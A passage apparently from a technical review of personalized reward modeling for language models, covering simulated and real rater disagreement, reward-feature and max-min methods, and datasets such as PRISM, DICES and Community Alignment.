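The cancellation of slopes may explain this result. In pooled data at p = 0.7, training consistently pushes the network only toward a score that rewards all thirteen features at once. Nothing pushes it to represent adverbs and antonyms separately, so the last layer has no separate signals to reweight. The experiment doesn't settle the matter, though, because the refitted layer also had 1,024 weights to fit from only ten comparisons, while the reward-feature model had 32. A fairer test would compress the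 frozen features to 32 dimensions first, or allow many more comparisons. The partial recovery in Scenario 2 also suggests that a rater-blind network sometimes keeps the features needed, perhaps because pretraining already leads a language model to represent helpfulness and truthfulness but seldom requires it to count alliterations.

Barreto and colleagues also tested raters and users from different populations, holding p at 0.65 for the users and varying it for the raters. The mismatch hurt both models, but it hurt the single reward model much more, and increasingly so as the raters approached p = 0.5. A company whose raters disagree more than its customers do would have this problem, because its training data would only weakly reflect the preferences its customers share.

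They also repeated the best-of-n test with two larger Gemma models, which each generated 20 responses per test prompt. The single reward model and the reward-feature model each selected the response they scored highest, and the user's true reward vector was used to judge which selection was better. The reward-feature model had 30 comparisons from each user. Its selections won more often, and the share of prompts on which users preferred them grew with the number of candidates.

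This design removes the awkward features of Scenario 2. No rater has to dislike the truth, the weights don't have to add up to zero, and p controls how much the users share. But the raters are still idealized. They never make mistakes, and their tastes are weighted sums of a common set of features, as the reward-feature model assumes. They also never tire, although training uses 3,200 comparisons per rater (6,000 steps with 32 comparisons each, spread over 60 raters).

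### Reward models in place of raters

As a step toward real preferences, Barreto and colleagues used eight public reward models as raters. Each had learned from human comparisons, so its scores reflect the opinions of some group, and nobody had designed those opinions to fit a weighted sum. In each of eight rounds, seven models labelled the training data and the eighth served as the held-out user. A parallel experiment used PersonalLLM, a dataset in which ten reward models had scored every response.

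The eight models agreed too often to stand in for opposed raters, because each is a single reward model that averages over its own raters. Barreto and colleagues therefore discarded every example on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. This left 23,614 of UltraFeedback's 60,829 training examples, or 39%. If each model's preference had been a coin toss, 71% would have remained.

On the examples that remained, the reward-feature model matched or beat the single reward model and the refitted one in most rounds, using 50 comparisons from the held-out model. This result is encouraging, but it applies to data chosen for disagreement. On the other 61% of examples, at least six of the eight models agreed, so following the majority would work well.

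If the filter counted all eight votes, it also biases the test against the single reward model. When the models split four to four, the seven that remain after one is held out always favor the response it rejected, by four to three. A single reward model that had learned their majority view perfectly would get every such example wrong. On a five-to-three split, it would be right in five of the eight rounds. Its average accuracy could therefore be no higher than 62.5%, and it would fall below 50% if more than a fifth of the examples were ties. An adaptive model can exploit this pattern because it can learn from the 50 comparisons that the held-out model tends to vote against the rest, which may explain part of the reward-feature model's advantage.

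Barreto and colleagues conjecture that their model would have a larger advantage with real users, because training each reward model has already removed some of the disagreement among its raters.

### From simulated raters to people

Eldagla and colleagues tested a closely related model on simulated users with opposed preferences and on real people. They built 60 simulated users, who each liked some of ten concepts and disliked others, and had them all judge the same responses. In 37% of the distinct response pairs, at least two users preferred different responses. A single direction fitted to everyone's choices predicted 52% of held-out choices, while a direction fitted to each individual user predicted 91%. This reproduces the collapse in Scenario 2 with a different network, different text and a different fitting method.

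This result doesn't contradict the finding about refitting, even though Eldagla and colleagues also used frozen features from a reward model that doesn't distinguish raters. They defined their users' tastes as directions in that model's feature space, so the features had to contain information about those tastes. Barreto and colleagues defined theirs by counting things in the text, which doesn't guarantee that the features contain this information.

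In a second control, Eldagla and colleagues took real response pairs from PRISM and planted two groups of raters with exactly opposite preferences along one direction. A shared direction then scored 57%, while personal directions scored 88%.

The advantage disappeared on choices that people had actually made. Removing the personal part of each user's weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point on Community Alignment, a dataset of comparisons by people in five countries. Restricting the test to users with at least 200 comparisons made no difference. When a new user's weights were fitted from five comparisons, accuracy was about one percentage point lower than with the shared direction. The reward-feature model had similarly done worse than the generic model when it had very little data. The shared direction alone predicted 70.5% of held-out choices on Community Alignment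 and 63.3% on PRISM.

This counts against the conjecture that real users would widen the gap, though it doesn't refute it. The frozen features may have lost what the real users disagreed about. The planted controls can't rule this out, because the planted preferences were in the features from the start. Training the whole network with rater identities, as Barreto and colleagues did, might reveal differences that a model on frozen features misses. Nobody has yet reported that experiment on PRISM or Community Alignment with enough comparisons per person to make it comparable with the simulations.

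Some earlier evidence that personal weights help on real data has also weakened. Eldagla and colleagues found an error in the published code for LoRe, the method they build on. The code formatted each chosen response as ordinary text and each rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response by its punctuation. After they corrected this and a second error in how the code read the pretrained reward model, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

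*P-GenRM* (2026) similarly reports that a single Bradley-Terry reward model is 63% to 71% accurate on real users' comparisons. That is well above the 50% accuracy in Scenario 2, so these users must have many preferences in common.

### Can a language model infer a user's taste from examples?

Barreto and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o could predict a user's next choice from past choices, without reward vectors. They gave each model ten past choices by a simulated user with thirteen likes and dislikes. Both performed at about chance, while the reward-feature model reached 71% with the same number of examples.

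Both language models date from 2024 and are now several generations old. The prompt was also poorly suited to predicting personal tastes, such as whether somebody likes adverbs, because it instructed the models to be an impartial judge of quality and "as objective as possible". The March 2025 version also told them to ignore length, an instruction that the NeurIPS version dropped. Barreto and colleagues suspect that the models applied their own standards instead of using the examples. As a check, they simulated a user whose choices depended only on GPT-4's helpfulness scores. Gemini predicted 63% of this user's choices without any examples and 62% with ten.

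Newer tests still find the approach weak, at least with the models they used. *P-GenRM* reports that language-model judges with examples in the prompt were 52% to 58% accurate on real users' comparisons, below the single reward model on the same kind of data. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), Qwen3-4B, a small open model, received a description of the user and compared candidate texts in a knockout tournament, with 49.9% accuracy. The test defined preferences by word overlap with a reference text, so the result is more about imitating a user's style than judging what the user would like. A reward model trained on users' data improved that overlap by 15.5% over a random choice, compared with 1.3% for the tournament. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes a middle course, in which the reward model trains briefly on the user's past comparisons when it is used, instead of only reading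 them.

*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on responses that differ in how well they meet one user's stated needs. The best model stayed below 76%. Reward models reached 70% to 75% without seeing any information about the user, because personal requirements overlap with general ones such as clear structure and practical advice. A judge that received the user's actual requirements scored 98% to 99%. The overlap helps these models in the same way that the correlated qualities helped the single reward model in Scenario 1. To close the remaining gap of more than 20 points, they would have to learn about the individual user.

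## Who loses when one opposed group is larger?

A single reward model serves two opposed groups equally badly when they are the same size. If one group is larger, the pooled preference is closer to that group's, and the smaller group can end up worse off than if the developer had never trained on preferences. Chakraborty and colleagues state this as a theorem, which they call an impossibility result, and test it on two language models.

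### From diversity to the alignment gap

Chakraborty and colleagues define the diversity between two groups as the total variation distance between their preferences, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' probabilities for each outcome. A comparison has only two outcomes, so for one pair of responses the diversity is the absolute difference between the two groups' probabilities of picking y. Opposed groups with a reward gap of 2 pick y 88% and 12% of the time, so their diversity on that pair is 0.76.

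Let η(u) be group u's share of the data. With two groups, the distance between group u's preference and the pooled preference that the single reward model fits is exactly

(1 − η(u)) × diversity

If the groups with the gap of 2 split 80/20, the pooled preference is 73%. That is 15 points from the larger group's 88% and 61 points from the smaller group's 12%. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves that, in general, the smaller group is further from the pooled preference, and that its distance grows as the larger group grows.

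The next step turns a distance between preferences into a distance between reward vectors. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a small change in the weights can change a choice probability only by a limited amount, so preferences that are far apart imply weights that are far apart. If w* is the single model's reward vector and w_u is the group's own, then

‖w* − w_u‖ ≥ ε (1 − η(u)) / 4D

Here D is an upper limit on the size of a response's features, and ε measures how distinctive the group is. ε equals the group's distance from some other group j minus the distance from j to the furthest remaining group. With only two groups there is nothing to subtract, so ε is their diversity.

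The last step concerns the policy. The alignment gap for a group is the value of the group's own best policy minus the value of the policy trained on the single reward. Both values use the group's own rewards and include the KL penalty. The theorem's lower bound is

alignment gap ≥ λ ε (1 − η(u)) / (64 τ² L D²)

The number λ is small if some changes in the weights barely affect the rewards of actual responses. L is large if the policies give some responses very low probabilities, as they do for any particular long text. The guaranteed gap is therefore close to zero in practice, so the theorem is more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size. The proof also omits a square at the end. Restoring it replaces ε(1 − η(u)) with its square, which makes the bound even smaller but leaves the direction unchanged.

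As a group shrinks, ε stays the same because it depends on what the groups want, not on their size. Only the factor 1 − η(u) changes. It is 0.5 for a group with half of the raters, 0.8 for a group with a fifth and 0.91 for a group with one in eleven, and it can never exceed 1. So the guaranteed reward mismatch at most doubles as a group shrinks from half of the raters to a very small minority. For the larger group, the factor falls toward zero.

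With more than two groups, the proof uses "minority" to mean the most distinctive group, which need not be the smallest. If 60% of raters want one thing and two groups of 20% each want nearly the same opposite thing, the 60% count as the minority. If three groups are equally far apart, ε is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing, although pooling still serves all three badly.

### Why every single policy has a gap

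The word "impossibility" suggests that some better reward could succeed where the single reward model fails. But the gap is measured against each group's own best policy π_u, and for this objective it has an exact form:

alignment gap of policy π for group u = τ × KL(π ‖ π_u)

This is zero only if π is the same policy as π_u. One policy can't equal two different policies, so whenever the groups' best policies differ, any single policy leaves a gap for at least one group, even if it was trained with perfect knowledge of what both groups want.

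The choice of reward affects who bears the loss. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model, τ = 1, and raters split 80/20 into two groups with reward gaps of +2 and −2 between the responses. A policy trained on the single reward produces the larger group's favorite 73% of the time. Its alignment gap is 0.09 for the larger group and 1.00 for the smaller one, while the untrained reference model has a gap of 0.43 for both. Training lowers the average gap across all raters from 0.43 to 0.27, but the smaller group's gap more than doubles. The theorem makes more sense as a result about how unequally a single reward spreads the loss than as proof that another approach could avoid it.

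### Film reviews: neglect without conflict

In a small test, Chakraborty and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small, early language model, to write film reviews. They simulated two groups of raters. The larger group, which made 80% of the comparisons, preferred the more positive review, and the smaller group preferred the shorter one. After training on a single reward, the model wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the smaller group wanted.

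The larger group is indifferent to length and the smaller one to sentiment, so their reward vectors are at right angles rather than opposed, and a short, positive review satisfies both. Chakraborty and colleagues' own method produced such reviews. The experiment is evidence that training can neglect a minority even when serving it would not make the majority worse off.

Pooling alone doesn't fully explain that neglect. If sentiment and brevity were independent and normally distributed with equal spreads, the best single reward model would weight them 4 to 1, in proportion to the groups' shares. Training on that reward should still shorten the reviews somewhat. Perhaps longer reviews also tend to be more positive, or reinforcement learning raised sentiment first because that was easier.

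### Seven billion parameters and real conflict

The larger test used Tulu2-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, and data from *Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 had simulated the raters in that data, following a one-sentence instruction for each group. In the first pair of groups, one wanted responses that an elementary school student could easily understand, and the other wanted responses that only a PhD student in the field could understand. In the second pair, one wanted concise responses and the other wanted very informative ones. In the third, one wanted friendly, funny responses and the other wanted unfriendly ones.

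Chakraborty and colleagues varied the ratio of raters in the first pair and tested the single reward model on both groups. They also trained a policy with each reward model and had GPT-4 compare its responses with the original Tulu2-7B's, according to each group's wishes.

| Ratio of raters | Accuracy, larger group | Accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
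| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |

The larger group here prefers the simple responses. When it outnumbers the smaller group 10 to 1, the reward model predicts the smaller group's preferences less accurately than a coin toss would, and the smaller group prefers the original model to the trained one.

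The smaller group's accuracy falls 22 points as the ratio between the groups goes from 1:1 to 2:1, but only 7 more by 10:1. The larger group's accuracy hardly changes after 2:1. This fits the theory for opposed groups, in which any majority is enough for the scores to follow the larger group's ranking, and a bigger majority only widens the gaps between scores.

A developer who looked only at overall accuracy could miss the drop in accuracy for the smaller group. Chakraborty and colleagues report that average accuracy falls from 68.6% at 1:1 to 56.8% at 10:1, but their average gives both groups equal weight. Weighted by the number of raters, accuracy at 10:1 is 68.9%, slightly higher than at 1:1.

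In this experiment, the two groups' accuracies add up to 137% at 1:1 and 114% at 10:1. If groups with exactly opposite preferences had judged the same pairs, their accuracies would add up to 100% at any ratio, and accuracy at 1:1 would have been 50% instead of 68.6%.

The most likely reason is how Jang and colleagues made the pairs. A language model wrote two responses under a group's instruction, and GPT-4 then picked the one that followed it better. The first group's pairs therefore contained two simple responses, and the second group's contained two expert ones. A single score can satisfy both groups if it favors the simpler of two simple texts and the more technical of two technical texts. Both groups presumably also reject responses that are wrong or irrelevant.

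Other response pairs produce far more conflict between the same tastes. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of Jang and colleagues' data that pairs responses written under different instructions. At least two of the six simulated users disagreed with the majority on 98% of the comparisons, and always siding with the majority would match any one user only 51% to 59% of the time. Three perfectly opposed pairs of users would split every comparison three to three. So the accuracy of a single reward model at a 1:1 ratio depends heavily on which responses the raters compare, even if their tastes stay the same.

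### Clustering raters and training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues' remedy has two stages. In the first, they learn one reward model per group without being told who belongs to which. They start with two reward models and alternate between two steps, a procedure called expectation-maximisation:

1. Assign each rater to the reward model that gives the highest probability to all of that rater's choices taken together.
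2. Refit each reward model to the choices of the raters assigned to it.

The assignment becomes reliable quickly because evidence multiplies across choices. Suppose the two models have gaps of +1 and −1 on every pair a rater sees. If the rater agrees with the first model on seven of ten pairs, the choices are e⁴, or about 55, times as probable under that model as under the other. The procedure sorted every rater correctly after four rounds on all three pairs of groups. It requires a record of which choices came from the same person, and the developer has to choose the number of groups.

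In the second stage, a single policy learns from all the reward models. At each step, the developer calculates every group's average reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest average, while keeping the KL penalty. This max-min rule comes from the egalitarian idea that a society should do as well as possible by its worst-off members.

Comparisons determine only the differences between rewards, so the groups' average rewards are not directly comparable. A group whose rewards all happened to come out ten points higher would probably never count as worst off. The published algorithm does not put the groups' rewards on a common scale.

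The results favor the max-min policy. It beat the original Tulu2-7B 57.5% of the time for the group that wanted simple responses and 60.0% of the time for the group that wanted expert ones, compared with 55.1% and 45.1% for the policy trained on the 10:1 single reward. The other two pairs of groups show the same pattern. The max-min policy won 56.0% of the time for the group that wanted informative responses and 55.6% of the time for the group that wanted unfriendly ones, compared with 46.0% and 45.0% for the single-reward policy.

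This comparison unfairly favors the max-min policy, though. Chakraborty and colleagues describe its training data as evenly divided between the two groups, so the fair comparison is with the single reward trained at 1:1, which reached 56.0% and 52.0%. Averaged over the three pairs, the second group's win rate is 57% with max-min and 53% with the balanced single reward. Each win rate is based on at most 50 prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, so a 4-point difference could easily be due to chance.

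If two groups were exact opposites and the reference model gave both the same average reward, the max-min policy would be the reference model itself, since any change that raised one group's average reward would lower the other's. The max-min policy had a win rate above 50% with all six groups, which again suggests that the groups shared some preferences.

### Smaller minorities

An experiment with evenly split groups can't show whether max-min training works for a small minority, where it matters most. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) reran the film-review experiment with smaller and smaller minorities. As the minority shrank, the max-min policy served it worse, and it needed a share of about 20% to come near parity with the majority. They assumed that the developer knew each rater's group, so poor clustering can't be the cause. A small group supplies too few comparisons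 to fit its own reward model well, so training for the worst-off group optimizes a badly estimated reward.

In a second version, the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were mainly positive but also short. Under the max-min policy, the minority's average score (out of 1) was 0.67 when it supplied 20% of the data and 0.59 when it supplied 1%. A policy trained on the groups' true rewards scored 0.81. Mukherjee and colleagues then let both groups' reward models share a layer of features learned from everyone's comparisons, which raised the scores to 0.73 and 0.69. Sharing helps because both groups like brevity, so the model can learn to recognize it from the majority's data. The minority's own comparisons are still needed because they are the only evidence of how much the minority cares about each feature.

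The pattern was less regular on school mathematics problems, where the majority wanted brief answers and the minority wanted elaborate ones. Sharing features helped the minority when it made up 10% or less, but the original max-min method did better at 15% and 20%. The max-min score was higher at 1% than at 5%, so chance differences between training runs probably explain some of these results.

### Other simulations and one test on people

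*Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller simulation, with 60 raters and 971 comparisons. Each rater preferred concise, detailed or technical responses and followed that preference 80% to 85% of the time. A single reward model, a logistic regression on fixed text embeddings, predicted 46.9% of choices, which is within sampling error of chance (50%). Clustering the raters and fitting one model per cluster raised accuracy to 67.9%.

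Gopinadh and colleagues conclude that majority preferences dominate, based on a simulation in which the single model reached 56% for one group and only 40% and 41% for the others. But each group had exactly 20 raters, so there was no majority. The test set held about 80 comparisons per group, so each figure has a standard error of 5 or 6 points, and the difference may be partly luck. It could also reflect where the groups' preferences lay. The technical raters wanted 40 to 60 words, between the concise raters' 20 to 35 and the detailed raters' 60 to 90. On most pairs, a middle group agrees about length with one neighbor against the other, so its preference tends to win even if it is no larger than the others. The simulation supports separating raters, but it doesn't show how group size affects the results.

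*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the effect of group size. It simulated 500 users who each preferred one of five writing styles. An academic style was preferred by 60% of users, a business style by 25%, and three other styles by 5% each. A single reward model built on Qwen3-4B predicted 78.8% of choices for users who preferred the two most common styles and 31.5% for the other users.

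The second figure is roughly what this design should produce. Each comparison set a user's favorite style against one of the other four at random. A model that always ranked academic first, business second and the rare styles last would be correct about 93% of the time for the common styles and 25% of the time for the rare ones. A rare style would lose to both common styles and win, on average, half of its comparisons with the other rare styles. The model's accuracy for the minority is therefore far below 50% even though no two styles are exact opposites.

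Zhao and colleagues simulated 100 users by mixing the scores of PersonalLLM's ten reward models. They defined the minority as the 15% of users whose choices agreed least with everyone else's. The single reward model was 56.7% accurate for the minority and 87.9% accurate for the other users. Accuracy for the minority was still above chance because these users have more in common with the majority than an opposed group would.

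Zhao and colleagues also took a model that already received information about each user and trained it further on minority data alone. In the five-style population, its accuracy rose from 69.7% to 82.7% for the minority and fell from 78.4% to 49.4% for the majority. Their own method trains a specialist for each group and then teaches one model to imitate whichever specialist fits the user. It reached 74.5% for the minority and 78.7% for the majority, so it helped the minority without hurting the majority. Information about users is not enough by itself, since two other methods that had it did no better than 34% for the minority.

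All of these groups are artificial. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) tried clustering on 21 real people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. A pooled reward model predicted 52.1% of their choices, and separate models for two clusters predicted 53.2% and 52.7%. None of these models had learned much, so the small gain doesn't show that the raters agreed. In the same dataset, Dong and colleagues found that the majority's choice matched each of the five most active raters 81% to 87% of the time, so a competent pooled model should have done far better than 52%.

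## When is conflict to be expected in real rating data?

Designers choose how much simulated raters disagree, but disagreement among real raters is hard to measure because most preference datasets contain only one vote per pair, or a combined verdict if several people voted. For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) obtained the individual votes behind two datasets that had previously published only combined ones. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and said whether one was slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang, Wang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between a rater's scores for the two responses in a pair as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

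### How often raters split, and over what

Preferences on a pair diverge if some raters favor one response and some favor the other. This definition excludes pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. By this definition, preferences diverge on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, is 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2. It is 0 if raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 if they always agree, and it gives more weight to large disagreements than to small ones.

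A single dissenter is enough for a pair to count toward these rates, so they can be high even when raters have the same tastes. Suppose four raters have identical tastes and one response in each pair has a reward 2 higher than the other, so that each rater picks it 88% of the time. At least one of the four will dissent on about 40% of pairs. The 39% in MultiPref is therefore weak evidence of opposed tastes. A stricter test is whether raters have significant preferences in both directions on the same pair, which happened on 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

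Many milder disagreements are about whether one response is better at all. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five people compared 120 pairs of responses. In 63% of their disagreements, one person called a tie and another preferred one of the responses. When both had a preference, they agreed well, with a mean kappa of 0.68.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues read samples of the diverging pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by the cause of the raters' disagreement. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

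| Cause of the disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
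| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

For example, somebody asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response discussed the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other said in 53 words that it depends on the person. In another example, the model had to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response it described itself as a robust, scalable server, and in the other it displayed a command prompt and waited for input.

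Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than mistakes by the raters. Their evidence is that a careful reader can usually find a sensible reason for either choice. But the raters may not have had that reason, and someone who chose the shorter answer once may not do so again. Most pairs of responses differ in length, so a reader can usually cite length as the reason. When three of the researchers labelled the causes of disagreement in the same examples, they agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.59 and 0.58).

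The last row of the table shows a different kind of disagreement. If one rater notices a false statement and another misses it, they disagree because one made a mistake, not because their tastes are opposed, so a developer has no reason to satisfy both.

Published data can also understate conflict between raters. The original release of HelpSteer2 had about 10,000 examples because its creators had removed those with high disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues put them back, for a total of about 12,000.

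### Datasets that reward opposite things

Developers often train one reward model on a mixture of datasets, which can conflict even if the raters within each one mostly agree. In *What's In My Human Feedback?* (2026), Movva, Milli and colleagues compared the preferences in seven datasets after removing questions with objectively correct answers. For each dataset, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that described the difference between two responses using 32 features, of which about four applied to a typical pair. A language model then put each feature into words, such as "uses emojis". The researchers used logistic regression to estimate how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning when length is held constant.

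Each dataset has its own features, so Movva and colleagues chose twelve general ones for comparison and had a language model label 10,000 pairs per dataset for them. Several features helped a response in one dataset and hurt it in another. Flippant jokes make a response more likely to win on Reddit and Chatbot Arena but less likely in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset whose raters had different instructions for different parts. Arena's visitors strongly prefer an informal tone, which PRISM's participants strongly dislike. Reddit users reward responses that take a critical stance, while Community Alignment's raters penalise them.

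The datasets also conflict over refusals. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowers a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. In Arena, refusing a request lowers the win rate by 31 points, and Movva and colleagues confirmed that many of these refusals were correct responses to toxic requests.

Preferences can reverse between datasets because the prompts differ, even if the raters don't have opposed tastes. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowers a response's win rate by 34 points, although 75% of the raters describe themselves as politically center or left. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the question. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can in principle learn that jokes suit some conversations and not others. But the prompt can't resolve the conflict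 over refusals if similar harmful requests appear in both datasets with opposite votes.

### Datasets that record who rated what

To compare people rather than datasets, researchers need to know which votes came from the same person. Three public datasets record this with anonymous identifiers. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains ratings of 21 language models from people born in 75 countries. *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) contains judgments of whether chatbot conversations were safe. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, whose raters chose the best of four responses.

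| Dataset | Amount of data | Raters | Overlap between raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 8,011 conversations | 1,500 | Each person wrote their own prompts |
| DICES-990 | 990 conversations | 173 | 60 to 70 raters per conversation |
| DICES-350 | 350 conversations | 123 | Every rater judged every conversation |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | 3,603 | At least 10 raters on each of 2,582 prompts |

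PRISM's participants held conversations about anything they liked, their values or controversial subjects, and scored each response from 1 to 100 on a slider. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by these scores and found that the ranking depends on who is rating. Compared with the overall ranking, Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among African participants, Llama 7B seven places lower among Asian participants, and PaLM 2 four places lower among participants in the United States. Random samples of 100 people also produced quite different rankings, so chance may explain part of these regional shifts.

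In the US sample, the most popular model was a participant's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared with three others. Kirk and colleagues infer that no single model will satisfy everyone. This is probably true, but the figure is weak evidence of opposed preferences. Four equally good models would each be the first choice 25% of the time, so 45% could reflect small differences in quality and many participants who were nearly indifferent. Prompts shared by different people provide more direct evidence. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked whether God exists, or something very close to it, and Kirk and colleagues report that differences between people persisted on such shared prompts.

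DICES has the best overlap, but it records safety judgments instead of preferences between responses. Its conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. After removing 19 careless raters from DICES-350, Aroyo and colleagues had 104 judgments of each conversation. About 60% of all judgments were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Among racial groups, Latine raters agreed with one another most on one measure of agreement, and White raters did on two others. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), a statistical analysis of similar judgments, found that younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe. It found an effect of race or ethnicity only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the harm.

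The majority of DICES raters and a safety expert disagreed on 34% of the conversations. Only the expert called the conversation unsafe in 30% of all conversations, and only the majority did in 4%. Raters with opposed ideas of safety would differ in both directions about equally often. This imbalance suggests that the expert mostly had a stricter standard, since two raters can rank conversations identically from safest to least safe but use different thresholds for calling one unsafe. The age effect could also reflect a difference in strictness. Aroyo and colleagues say that more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from noise caused by rater error or poor task design.

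Before building Community Alignment, Zhang, Milli and colleagues surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For everyday prompts, participants chose between a balanced response, two responses that leaned toward opposite values, and a default response from a Llama model. Some opposing pairs contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with economic and physical security. The researchers scored each choice from 0 at one pole to 1 at the other and averaged each participant's scores. In every country, these averages formed a single hump centered near "balanced", with a substantial share of people in each of the four quadrants formed by the two value dimensions.

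The survey suggests that most people are moderate and smaller numbers lean clearly each way, whereas two camps like Ann's and Dan's would have produced two humps. Some of the spread is also due to chance. If about seven of a participant's twenty prompts concerned a given pair of values, the average score of someone who picked at random among the three written responses would have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15, so many such people would appear to lean one way.

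### How often raters contradict themselves

Someone with a lasting preference should usually make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. They repeated 74% of the choices they had first marked "much better" but only 59% of those marked "slightly better". The sample is tiny, but the researchers found the slight preferences so inconsistent that they excluded them when testing their model.

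A rater who picks a given response with probability q each time makes the same choice twice with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 68% when q is 80%. Two people with identical tastes and the same q would also agree 68% of the time, so they would disagree on about a third of pairs. This estimate may exaggerate the noise somewhat, because some people who changed their answer may have switched to a tie rather than to the other response.

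In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in larger datasets. In most preference datasets, no one sees the same item twice, but PRISM's participants sometimes typed the same thing more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person typed "Hello" three times, received the same greeting each time and gave it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54.

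Of the 44 contradictions in which the prompt, response and model were identical, 25 were classified as non-attitudes, where the rater had no real opinion and answered because the task required it. Another 14 were classified as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever strikes them, so the same answer about Kanye West can seem fair or evasive. Four came from mistakes such as misreading, and only one seemed to reflect a real but unsettled view.

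These contradictions may matter less for comparisons than they seem. PRISM's participants usually scored several responses side by side, so a greeting may get a lower score when shown next to a better one. Someone who scores everything 30 points higher on a good day still ranks the responses the same way, and a reward model trained on comparisons learns only from the ranking.

Ghafouri and colleagues also studied PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts are. The same person's ratings of two prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points higher on average than the other half, and removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict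 on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased toward permissive judgments and won't average out. Part of the pattern could be a ceiling effect, since a rater who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

### A lasting difference in taste

To show that two people are opposed on a feature, a researcher needs many comparisons from each of them, not just one split vote, and the feature must consistently push their choices in opposite directions. Few studies have measured this, but Movva and colleagues did so on Community Alignment, where the median rater made 67 comparisons. They gave each rater a separate weight for a feature and assumed these weights were normally distributed with mean β and standard deviation τ. A weight of β means that a one-standard-deviation increase in the feature multiplies the odds of choosing a response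 by e^β.

The table gives the estimates for the five features on which raters differ most and for one on which they differ very little. The last column, calculated from the normal distribution, is the share of raters whose weight has the opposite sign to the average weight.

| Feature of the response | β | τ | Raters with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prose instead of a list | −0.37 | 0.42 | 19% |
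| Drafted text in prose, without an outline or template | −0.25 | 0.22 | 13% |
| Practical suggestions instead of philosophical or ethical critique | 0.39 | 0.22 | 4% |
| Emphasis on environmental sustainability | −0.28 | 0.22 | 10% |
| Cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details | −0.26 | 0.21 | 11% |
| Emphasis on outdoor activities | −0.02 | 0.07 | 39% |

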